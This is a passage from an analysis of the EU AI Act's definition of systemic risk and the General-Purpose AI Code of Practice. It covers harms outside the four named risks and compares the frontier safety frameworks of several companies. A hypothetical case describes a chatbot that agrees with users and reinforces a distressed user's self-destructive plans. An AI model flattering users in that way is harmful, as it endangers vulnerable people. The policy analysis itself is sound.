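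Another argument for the short list is that risks outside the four may be harder to measure and so less suited to risk tiers. A company can define a tier for cyber offence by the kind of attack a model can complete. It is harder to say how much lower a model must score foreign applicants before the risk becomes unacceptable, or how many false answers are too many. Models can also score well on one test of bias and badly on another, for example when one measures explicit bias and the other implicit bias.

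Experts in the relevant fields seem less pessimistic. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that providers could take against four systemic risks, including harmful bias and discrimination and harm to democratic processes. One measure was a clear limit on risk or capabilities, set by a third party, beyond which a model's development or release would be halted. At least 51% of the experts agreed that such limits would effectively reduce each of the four risks, and 97% thought them technically feasible. At least 70% agreed that risk assessments before release would effectively reduce each risk.

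The survey is only indirect evidence. Uuk and colleagues asked whether measures would work, not how to measure bias, and a limit on bias is useless without a way to measure it. They assumed that the law would require the measures and that companies would carry them out well under competent regulators. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where people would have to turn a general limit into a number.

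A better reply is that Article 3(65) does not require a risk to be measurable. A harm can be likely and severe even if nobody can quantify it precisely. The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Harmful manipulation also remained one of the four named risks, although the tests in use do not measure it directly.

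The Digital Services Act also shows that a regulator can enforce a duty to assess risk without numerical tiers. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the systemic risk of illegal products, PPC Land reports. The Commission objected that Temu had relied on a generic analysis of its sector instead of evidence about its own platform. A model provider could likewise test its own model for bias, and the AI Office could judge the quality of the evidence.

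Difficulty of measurement is therefore a fair reason to be flexible about tiers, but not to treat a harm as outside the definition. On the level reading, however, somebody has to compare an advanced model with weaker ones, and the comparison may be inconclusive without a good test of bias. This uncertainty would help a provider if the Commission wanted to fine it for ignoring bias.

### What other EU laws already cover

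When the chairs shortened the list in March 2025, they wrote that other laws dealt with some serious risks better. The table shows how far four sets of rules cover the two harms.

| Rules | Who has the duty | Biased output at scale | Mass false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | Yes, as a risk to non-discrimination | Yes, when the false content appears on the platform, including from a built-in model |
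| General Data Protection Regulation | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which can include a model's maker | Partly, when the output relies on personal data | Only false statements about identifiable people |
| AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Providers and users of systems for listed purposes, such as hiring | Yes, for the listed purposes | Only for the listed purposes |
| AI Act's transparency rules | Providers and users of chatbots and generated content | No | They require disclosure that AI produced the content, not that it be true |

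The high-risk rules also cover biased hiring, but after this year's amendments they don't start to apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, the AI Act places no such duties on companies that sell hiring tools. Hacker and colleagues add that these duties are lighter than those on providers of models with systemic risk. They also apply one product at a time. A company that tests its own tool may find a small bias and judge it tolerable, without knowing that hundreds of other tools share it because they run on the same model. Only the model's maker is in a position to see the common cause.

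The gaps are wider for false content. Many ordinary chatbots fall outside the listed high-risk purposes. Data protection law can help someone like the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to child murder, because the falsehood concerned an identifiable person. But a wrong answer about a medicine's dose is not personal data. The transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, do not fill the gap either. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface told Soares that people cannot tell from a label whether content is accurate, misleading or manipulative.

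A harm covered by another law can still fall under Article 3(65). Cyberattacks, for example, are crimes throughout the EU but remain a named risk. The Code's preamble describes other EU laws as complementing the chapter, not replacing it.

The images that users made with Grok, xAI's model, show both the value and the limits of relying on other laws. Help Net Security reports that the Commission began formally investigating X in January 2026 because doctored sexual images, and possibly child sexual abuse material, had appeared there. Because the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, it did not have to show that such images were specific to high-impact capabilities. That would have been difficult, since weaker image models can make them too. This favours the short list, because the Commission could use an existing law against an unlisted harm without having to meet the definition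 in Article 3(65).

But the investigation began after the images had spread. The Digital Services Act applied because the images appeared on a very large platform, and its duties fall on X as the operator. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, so pressure on one can change the behaviour of the other. If an independent developer had sold the same model to a hundred small apps, the Commission could not have used the Digital Services Act against the developer.

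Lawmakers have since amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. For such images, the ban does more than a fifth named risk would have, because it also covers systems that run on cheap and outdated models. But it takes effect more than ten months after the Commission opened its investigation, and a ban can cover only harms that lawmakers already recognise. A ban would also be unsuitable for biased rankings and false answers, which are defects in otherwise lawful products. Banning chatbots that sometimes make mistakes would ban all chatbots, so the realistic choice is between requiring someone to look for such defects before release and requiring it only after people have been harmed.

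## What the Code requires for risks outside the four

Measure 2.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter requires signatories to look for defects before release. It sets out two ways a risk can enter the assessment. Signatories add the four named risks without asking whether they meet the Act's definition. They also search for other risks and decide for themselves which of those are systemic.

The open route has three steps. The signatory:

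- compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", starting from the five types of harm in Appendix 1.1;
- analyses the characteristics of each risk on the list, such as its nature and its sources;
- identifies, on the basis of that analysis, the systemic risks that stem from the model.

To identify risks outside the four, a signatory to the Code starts with harms to people and society, then looks for their causes in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this process in the opposite order, starting with the model's capabilities. A search that started there would easily find ways to misuse a strong model, but it could miss harms that come from a model's weaknesses, such as wrong answers about medicines.

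The word "could" sets a low bar for putting a risk on the list. This is consistent with Article 55, which in Mishcon de Reya's copy covers "possible" systemic risks that "may stem from" a model. The third step has no such word, and the Code has no express rule for a risk that is still doubtful after the analysis.

### What goes on the list

The five types are the interests that Article 3(65) protects, from public health to society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 adds examples, including public mental health, freedom of expression, radicalising content and the environment. A signatory that left environmental damage off its list because Article 3(65) does not mention the environment would overlook one of the Code's examples.

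When compiling the list, a signatory must consider three kinds of information. The first is research that isn't tied to a particular model, such as literature reviews, forecasts and surveys of vulnerable groups. The second is what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the AI Office and certain expert bodies.

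The Code does not fix the number of risks on the list or how finely to divide them, and the division can decide whether a risk counts as systemic. A company could list "harm to public mental health" as one risk, or it could list harm to teenagers, harm to people with delusions and harm to lonely adults separately and conclude that none of them alone has a significant impact on the Union market. The good-faith rule in the chapter's preamble counts against dividing a risk to reach that conclusion, but no measure forbids it.

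The instructions are also circular. Measure 2.1 relies on information gathered under Measure 3.1, but Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information "relevant to the systemic risk", which assumes they have already identified one. The chapter allows for this to some extent by stating that parts of the analysis may need repeating. In practice, a signatory has to begin with a general search, and the Code sets no minimum depth for it.

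The law firm Paul, Weiss noticed the same lack of detail about the Framework. According to its *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the final Code has less detail than earlier versions about what these frameworks should include and puts more weight on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission may be hoping for a consensus among companies. A consensus could form on cyber offence, which every signatory has to assess, but it is less likely on a risk that only one or two companies recognise.

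### Deciding which risks are systemic

Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk, which repeat the three conditions of Article 3(65), and six contributing characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility.

Measure 2.1 does not expressly require a signatory to reject a risk that lacks one of the three essential characteristics, and the appendix provides only that the characteristics "inform" identification. But the word "essential" implies that a risk must have all three, and *Regulating AI Agents* also treats them as required. On this reading, the contributing characteristics help with doubtful cases but cannot make up for a missing essential one.

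The Code adds almost nothing to the Act's wording on these conditions. Carey calls systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, and Appendix 1.2.1 leaves the signatory to resolve that uncertainty. To judge specificity, the signatory has to know what weaker models can do. Measure 3.1 mentions market analyses of other models' capabilities as one possible source of information, but it does not specify which models to compare or how large the difference must be.

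The sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3 are more concrete. They include a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the circumstances of its release and use, such as the number of users. In its answers to questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the European Commission says that several of these sources put the Act's risk-management duties into practice, such as the capability to operate autonomously, access to tools, the level of human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. The answers are not binding, but a signatory that ignored these sources when assessing a model built for such work would be disregarding the regulator's published view.

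Appendix 1.3 lists discriminatory bias as a source of systemic risk, but a source is only a possible cause. A company can therefore accept that its model has this bias and still decide that the resulting harm is not systemic.

### Who makes the decision

The signatory makes the decision, and Measure 8.1 governs how it divides the work internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this measure as the one most in need of clarification. Measure 8.1 creates four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and providing assurance that the process is adequate.

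The measure also describes an arrangement presumed to be sufficient. Executives who run the business activities that create the risk, such as a head of research or product, own the risk and manage its assessment. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that process and conducts risk assessments. This person must not be responsible for the activities that may produce the risk. A board committee oversees both.

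The Code treats identification as part of risk assessment, so under this arrangement the head of product and the chief risk officer both have a role in deciding whether an unlisted risk is systemic. Measure 8.1 does not specify who makes the final decision, so if they disagree about whether a popular feature harms users, the outcome depends on the company's own rules. Measure 8.3 gives the risk officer some support, since it mentions incentives against excessive risk-taking and open challenge of decisions as signs of a healthy risk culture.

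The Code doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree with a signatory's list of systemic risks. Independent evaluators test the model for the risks on that list. The preamble recognises the importance of involving civil society, academics and other affected groups in understanding a model's effects, but no measure requires a signatory to show them the list.

### Limits on the signatory's judgement

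The first constraint is the wording of Appendix 1.1, under which the five types "apply" to the search and signatories "will draw upon" the examples when compiling their lists. The Code uses "will" for its commitments, so signatories must consider the examples, but they don't have to list every one. A company might consider risks to animals, conclude that its model could not plausibly cause any on a large scale, and leave them out. It would break its commitment if it never considered them.

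The Commission's report on Measure 8.1 interprets the Code much as a court interprets legislation, considering its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also applies the principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. Applying the same method to Measure 2.1 would weigh against accepting a token search. If a company could satisfy the open route with one general sentence about fundamental rights, the route would add nothing to the four named risks.

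A signatory must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, whether they send it directly or publish it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and that Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford is the Lead Scientific Adviser. Signatories must also consider information from other initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. They do not have to follow any of this information. If the panel published evidence that chatbots worsen depression, a signatory would find it very hard to leave that risk off its list, but it could still decide at the third step that the risk was not specific to advanced models.

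Two principles in the preamble deal with doubt. The good-faith rule covers doubts about the meaning of Appendix 1 and refers signatories to Article 3(65). For example, it helps decide whether "public mental health" includes mild but very common harm. The precautionary principle covers gaps in the scientific evidence. Under this principle, signatories should also extrapolate current adoption rates, so a company can't dismiss a harm simply because few people use its newest product today.

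Signatories must also interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The AI Office could therefore use guidance to settle how all signatories should compare an advanced model with weaker ones.

### How the duties compare

Once a signatory identifies an unlisted risk as systemic, almost all the duties that apply to the four named risks apply to it too.

| Duty | Named risk | Unlisted risk found systemic | Unlisted risk not found systemic |
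|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model evaluations, risk modelling and an estimate of probability and severity (Measures 3.2 to 3.4) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent external evaluation, with exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criteria for an acceptable level of risk (Measure 4.1) | Risk tiers | Risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | None |
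| Forecast of when a model will pass the next tier (Measure 1.1) | Yes | Only if the risk has tiers | No |
| No release until the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Content of the Model Report (Measure 7.3) | Full results | Full results | A description of the search |
| Serious incident reports (Measure 9.3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the two middle columns is small. Under Measure 4.1, risk tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of what the model can do, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. For an unlisted risk that tiers do not suit, a signatory may use "other appropriate" criteria, which do not have to be measurable. It could, for example, rely on the judgement of a panel of doctors. It still has to justify the criteria, explain how they ensure that the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its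 tests.

A signatory that does not use tiers for an unlisted risk also does not have to forecast when its future models will pose more of that risk, or describe in advance which safeguards each level of risk would require. The AI Office therefore gets less warning of how the risk is likely to develop.

CSET acknowledges that signatories set their own level of acceptable risk, but considers it a safeguard that they define the criteria in advance and cannot adjust them when they want to release a model. The safeguard is weaker for unlisted risks. A company knows years ahead that it will assess cyber offence, so it can set tiers before it trains a model. It may discover an unlisted risk only while assessing a particular model, and then it has to write the criteria when it may already have test results. The Framework has to be final two weeks before release, and an updated version needs a changelog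 explaining what changed and why. The AI Office could therefore see a late addition, but the Code would not prevent it.

The most natural reason for a company to claim the exemption from tiers is that the harm does not depend much on what the model can do. But in that case, the harm may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the company did not have to identify it as systemic. A safer justification is that the harm grows with capability but nobody can yet measure it well enough to set a tier.

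### The record of a rejected risk

The last column of the table shows where most of the protection against risks outside the four is lost. If a signatory decides that one of these risks isn't systemic, it does not have to test for it, reduce it or count it towards the model's overall systemic risk. That overall risk also has to be acceptable before release.

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the process for identifying risks that belong to the five types and to justify the systemic risks that the signatory found. It does not expressly require a list of rejected risks or the reasons for rejecting them. A short account of the sources consulted and the people involved might satisfy this wording. A stricter reading is possible, because the report must also contain the results of the identification and "any information relevant to understanding them", and it is hard to understand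 why only four risks are listed without knowing which others were rejected.

Measure 10.1 partly fills this gap. Signatories must track the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show the AI Office, on request, that they have followed the chapter. Rejecting a serious candidate risk is surely a key decision. The AI Office can therefore find out why a company rejected a risk, but it may have to ask, and it needs some reason to suspect that the risk exists before it can do so.

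For its most capable models on the market, a signatory generally has to send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months. Each update is based on a new assessment that starts with risk identification, so the signatory may reach a different conclusion about a risk it rejected earlier. The signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

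### Incidents that count whatever the list contains

Signatories must report serious incidents whether or not they identified the risk beforehand. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has to report when its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to one of the listed harms, or when it suspects this with reasonable likelihood. From the day it becomes aware of the model's involvement, it has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious physical or mental harm, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

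The fundamental rights category covers only breaches of legal obligations. If an employer's hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, in violation of EU equality law, the maker of the underlying model must report the incident once it learns of the model's role. Biased output that harms people without breaking any such law may not count.

Reporting also gives signatories a reason to look for harms that their assessments left out. Measure 9.1 requires them to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Without this review, a company could easily miss a risk it had rejected, because it directs its other monitoring at the systemic risks it has already identified.

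Each report begins with basic facts about the harm, the victim or affected group and the model's role. A later report must include a root cause analysis, and the signatory must use what it learns in its risk assessments. Under the preamble, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The weakness of reporting as a protection is that a company has nothing to report until somebody has suffered serious harm.

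### An example: prolonged chatbot use and mental health

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot on its own advanced model and lets other firms build companion apps on the same model. Some users talk to the chatbot for several hours a day. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Therapy Under the EU AI Act*, people increasingly turn to chatbots for emotional support because they are free and always available, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users can reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely to someone in distress.

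The company starts by listing risks. It would have no good reason to leave out harm to mental health, because Appendix 1.1 gives "public mental health" as an example and there are already reports of harm to users.

At the second step, it looks at the nature and sources of the risk. Two of the contributing characteristics apply, because the harm grows with the number of users and may be hard to reverse. Several sources in Appendix 1.3 also fit, including the capability to manipulate or persuade, the number of users, and use for purposes that do not match what the model is good at. A tendency to agree with users is not in the appendix, but the list of sources is open-ended.

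Companies could reach different conclusions at the third step. The market condition is likely to be met because of the model's reach, and the companion apps show how the harm could spread along the value chain. It is much harder to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company could argue that it is not, because people also become attached to apps that run on small, old models, and excessive agreement results from training. It could also argue that the risk is specific, because advanced models remember earlier conversations, sound more like a person and persuade better, so people talk to them for longer and trust them more. The answer depends on a comparison between advanced and simpler models, which the Code does not describe.

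If the company finds the risk systemic, it writes scenarios, such as a teenager whose growing hopelessness the model keeps confirming, or a companion app whose developer has removed the reminders to seek help. It then tests the model. Appendix 3.2 requires the tests to match the model's expected use, so the company has to simulate long conversations with the memory and voice features that its customers use. Single questions would miss a harm that develops over weeks. The evaluation team needs relevant expertise, which here probably means clinical psychologists as well as engineers. The company also has to look for qualified outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similarly safe to an earlier one.

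The company next estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and a qualitative rating such as "moderate" is enough. It also has to decide how much risk it would accept. For example, it could limit how often the model encourages a simulated user's self-destructive plans. Risk tiers have to be defined by capabilities, and this limit would measure a tendency, so it would probably count as another kind of criterion. The company would have to explain why tiers were unsuitable and leave a margin for the difference between simulated and real users.

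If the model fails, the company cannot release it until the risk has been reduced. The company could train the model to disagree more often, watch for signs of crisis in conversations, or give the makers of companion apps tools to do the same. Then it repeats the assessment from the start. The Model Report contains the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. After release, the company monitors the effects on users and gives independent evaluators access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The company does not have to forecast when its later models will become more harmful.

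**If the company does not find the risk systemic**, perhaps because weaker models cause the same harm to about the same degree, it has no duty under the Code to write scenarios, test long conversations or set a limit. The Model Report describes how the company searched for risks but might not mention mental health. The company's internal records should contain the reasons for the decision.

The named risk of harmful manipulation would not usually fill the gap, because ordinary emotional dependence falls outside it.

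Suppose that three months after release, a newspaper links a user's suicide to months of conversations with the chatbot. The company has to report the death within ten days of becoming aware that its model was involved. The Future of Life Institute describes this duty more narrowly than Measure 9.3 does, as applying when the harm can be attributed to the model rather than the system built on it. Measure 9.3 covers indirect involvement and reasonable suspicion, so the company would have to report even if a companion app's design had contributed to the death.

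The incident also informs the next assessment and can be a reason to update the Model Report early. But it may not change the company's conclusion. The death proves that the harm is severe, which the company may never have doubted. The company rejected the risk because it considered weaker models just as harmful, and one death involving an advanced model does not disprove that. The root cause analysis matters more. If it showed that the model's memory or persuasiveness had kept the user talking, the company would have evidence linking the harm to advanced capabilities, and its earlier decision would be much harder to defend.

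Other parts of the AI Act apply whichever conclusion the company reaches. The Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in a way that distorts people's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if that effect is unintended. Chatbots must also make clear that they are AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's guidelines suggest that a notice at the start may not be enough in long conversations with distressed users. A chatbot that qualifies as a medical device may face the stricter high-risk rules, but only from 2 August 2028.

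These rules apply to finished products, so the company must follow them for its own chatbot and the other firms must follow them for their companion apps. Each firm can add reminders or block certain conversations, but usually only the company can retrain the model they all share. If the company has decided that the risk is not systemic, the Code does not require it to retrain the model unless the AI Office disagrees.

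## What signatories have published about risks outside the four

A signatory that completes the Code's search for other systemic risks either identifies an additional risk to assess or has reasons for finding none. OpenAI and xAI have published neither in their Frameworks. Public accounts of Anthropic's, Google's and Microsoft's policies also report neither, but they mostly list categories of risk and explain little about how the companies chose them. The comparison below does not cover Amazon and Mistral AI, which have also signed the Code.

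### How much a signatory has to publish

The AI Office receives the full Frameworks and Model Reports, while the public may see only summaries. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of each document only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists an exception for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

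This rule does little to make rejected risks public. It ties publication to systemic risks, so a company that decides harm to privacy is not systemic can argue that it has nothing to publish about privacy. Critics could reasonably reply that publication is necessary to assess the risk, since outsiders can check a rejection only if they know about it, but the measure does not mention rejected risks.

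A company may therefore have considered a long list of harms, tested its model for some of them and reported this only to the AI Office, so the lack of published findings is not evidence that it didn't look for other risks.

### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and wrote that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks. The new framework applies relevant parts of that approach to legal requirements. It is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code.

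OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the catastrophic risks in the Californian law and the systemic risks in the AI Act. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. The company describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, outside experts and governments. On that basis, its framework "currently addresses" cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

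OpenAI does not go through the Code's five types of harm, name any other candidate risk or explain why none qualified. Its definition may be part of the reason. The figures in it are only examples, so smaller harms could count. But biased hiring and loss of privacy build up through many separate decisions, so there may be no single incident in which to count the damage, and a team that started from this definition could easily overlook both. The AI Act's definition, in Article 3(65), does not require a single incident.

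OpenAI explains that its safeguards for CBRN, one of the four named risks, mainly target biological and chemical threats because nuclear weapons require classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. This argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which can spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The framework contains no similar explanation for discrimination, privacy or false content.

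The document sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory". OpenAI thinks measures such as monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing the model beforehand. This approach is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. The Code's drafters made a similar argument about product-level risks when they took discrimination off the mandatory list. If a company can postpone tiers for a listed risk for this reason, it could use the same reason to leave out an unlisted risk entirely.

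### xAI's open process

xAI's (2026) framework, adopted on 30 June, follows the Code's method more closely. The company commits to compiling a taxonomy of risks, analysing their characteristics, identifying the systemic ones and developing scenarios for each. It also mentions all five interests that the Act protects.

However, xAI mentions them only as things that its four risk domains may harm, whereas the Code starts with them and then identifies the risks. xAI's approach would miss discrimination in hiring, because none of the four domains leads to it.

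xAI writes that it "may identify and assess other risks" where they are relevant to a particular model. The Code requires signatories to search for such risks, so "may" is too weak. xAI also promises a full assessment only once a year, rather than every six months, as is usual under the Code, so a rejected risk could wait longer to be reconsidered.

The risk identification section of xAI's framework does not mention the sexualised images that users had made with Grok, although Appendix 1.1 covers such images and the Commission was already investigating X over them. xAI may have concluded that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models, which would be a defensible legal argument, but the framework does not include it.

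xAI may still do some relevant work under another name. It trains its models against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and measures this tendency because it might worsen loss of control. The same tests could help find a chatbot that reinforces a distressed user's harmful plans. But xAI would be judging the results for signs that people might lose control of the model, so a model could pass and still be bad for its users' mental health.

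xAI refers to risk tiers without setting them out. CBRN, loss of control and cyber offence each have their own subsection on how the company addresses them, but harmful manipulation does not.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulatory requirements and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026, the compliance framework covers the four named risks and uses tiers to evaluate a model's capabilities. Under risk identification, the company says it also studies and assesses other areas, including discrimination, child safety and election integrity.

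Anthropic therefore examines harms that the Code's list leaves out, but it does not call them systemic risks or place them in the compliance framework. It may have concluded that discrimination does not meet the Act's definition, or it may have treated discrimination as a separate subject from the start. If discrimination were a systemic risk under the Code, Anthropic would need criteria for an acceptable level and could not release a model that failed them.

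Microsoft comes closest to giving a reason. It explains in its answers for the OECD, published as Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, that a general risk taxonomy and its Responsible AI Standard apply across its technologies. The frontier framework adds steps for defined high-risk capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

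This is a sensible way to organise the work, since biased hiring software and help with a biological weapon need different specialists. But if a bias in one of Microsoft's models met the conditions of Article 3(65), the Code's duties would apply whichever department dealt with it.

Google's policy is also built around capabilities, and it organises risk areas around thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, lists the areas in version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. They are three areas of misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), machine-learning research, and misalignment, which is exploratory.

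| Company | Risks in its framework | Treatment of other harms | Tiers or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The four named risks | No other risk named and no reasons given | For three of the four, not for harmful manipulation |
| xAI | The four named risks | "May" assess others, none named | Mentioned but not set out |
| Anthropic | The four named risks | Studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity separately | A tiered system |
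| Microsoft | The four named risks and advanced autonomy | Covered by general company policies | Thresholds for all five |
| Google | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment | Separate category for machine-learning research | Critical Capability Levels |

### Where companies go beyond the list

Automated AI research is the closest thing to an unlisted risk that signatories publicly recognise. It had its own entry only in the Code's first draft, but Google still gives machine-learning research its own category. The Future of Life Institute lists AI self-improvement among the categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

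None of the three presents this as an additional systemic risk under the Code. OpenAI moves it into loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it is the only part of the tiers that the company does not call exploratory. Even so, companies will evidently include a risk that is not on the Code's list in their own policies when they consider it serious enough. The risk they have included here grows directly with capability and is one their own engineers know well, which fits Carey's prediction that companies would favour what engineers can measure over fundamental rights.

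Safety frameworks can cover fundamental rights, however. Most frontier safety frameworks concentrate on CBRN, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that a minority also cover areas such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies on their published policies, quotes a developer that lists "bias and unlawful discrimination" among potential systemic risks. In the quoted passage, the developer refers to a risk analysis it designed itself and does not mention the Code, so this is not evidence that a signatory has used the Code's open route.

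The same developer scored only 10% for justifying and documenting its exclusions, because it had left out loss of control and automated AI research without explaining why. One could fairly apply the same test to companies that omit discrimination from their lists, and OpenAI's and xAI's public documents would do badly on it.

Being on the Code's list does seem to influence what companies write about a risk. Harmful manipulation had no category of its own in the framework xAI (2025) published in December or in Anthropic's description of its compliance framework that month. Both companies now include it.

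### METR's example of a fuller Framework

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer. The text is based mainly on the Code, though METR cautions that it may not fully comply. Anyone may copy it.

The version of August 2025 shows how a company could fill in the open route. The developer reviews risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It gives examples outside the four, namely critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, the welfare of non-humans, economic security and concentration of power. It always selects the four named risks and then considers the others against several criteria:

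- whether the risk stems from the model's advanced capabilities;
- whether it could have a significant effect on society at scale;
- how quickly the harm would occur, how easily people could repair it, whether it could cascade, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it;
- what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and where people will use it.

The developer's most useful promise is to publish in its model cards which specific risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. Measure 10.2 does not clearly require this, and neither OpenAI nor xAI makes the same promise in its framework.

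A developer applying this text to biased hiring would list discrimination as a risk to fundamental rights and compare its new model with weaker ones. If it found no increase in bias, its model card might need only a short paragraph describing the comparison and giving the result as the reason it had not selected discrimination. Outside researchers could repeat the test or object that the company had chosen an unsuitable weaker model. OpenAI's framework includes nothing similar for them to check.

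METR's sample is less helpful once a developer has selected a risk outside the four. In it, METR tells developers to define tiers for every selected risk, "not just the four key risks", which is stricter than the Code. But its detailed examples cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage by the model. Even for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four, METR uses a bracketed note to tell the developer to define a measurable tier. A company that wanted to limit discrimination would have to work out the limit itself.

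METR revised the sample in November 2025, partly to cover the Californian law as well. The revised criteria are closer to Article 3(65), because they now include whether a risk can spread at scale across the value chain. The passage on enumerating risks no longer gives examples of unlisted risks. METR added that it did not believe the sample was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer that copied the November passage would have a sound procedure for finding other risks but, like xAI, would not have named any.

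## Whether a voluntary code can limit the legal duty

The frameworks that OpenAI and xAI have published cover only the four named risks. If the Commission asked either company why it had not assessed discrimination, the company might answer that it had followed a code the Commission itself endorsed. Some members of the European Parliament worried about this kind of answer when the Code came out. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that they complained the Code narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty.

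### Two provisions on the same risks

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". Article 56(2) asks the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, to aim for codes that help identify the "type and nature" of those risks and their sources.

A provider could use the similar wording to argue that "possible systemic risks" in Article 55 now means the Code's four named risks. On this view, Article 3(65) is too open to yield a list of harms, Article 56 assigns that task to codes of practice, and thirteen experts completed it by naming the four.

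The argument that the code limits the legal duty fails for three reasons. Article 56(2) is addressed to the AI Office and the Board, so it cannot release a provider from a duty. It also calls for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and a code that replaced an open-ended duty with four named risks would cover less. Finally, companies choose whether to sign the code, but "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, as the AI Office acknowledged in December 2024. If the code defined the term, it would define Meta's legal duties even though Meta rejected it.

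The layout of the Code also counts against the argument. Article 56(2) mentions the type, nature and sources of systemic risks, and the first three parts of Appendix 1 cover these in the same order, all in open-ended terms. The four named risks are in a fourth part, which Article 56(2) does not call for. The parts that respond to Article 56(2) are therefore the ones signatories use to search for other risks.

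### What a provider gains by relying on a code

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A signatory can follow the Code's method of risk assessment and use its Framework and Model Reports to show that it did so, instead of devising its own method and persuading the Commission that it is suitable. The Act's preamble calls codes a "central tool" for compliance, but Article 55(2) is a rule about evidence, and the duty itself is set by Article 55(1).

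The same paragraph gives a stronger effect to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission must assume the provider has met its duties unless it can produce evidence to the contrary. Lawmakers used both expressions in one paragraph, so they presumably intended the difference.

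| Route | Effect under Article 55(2) | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a code of practice | The provider can use the code to demonstrate compliance | Open to providers since August 2025 |
| Comply with a harmonised standard | The Commission presumes that the provider complies, as far as the standard covers the duties | No standard for the systemic-risk duties yet |
| Use neither | The provider must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance | The route for non-signatories such as Meta |

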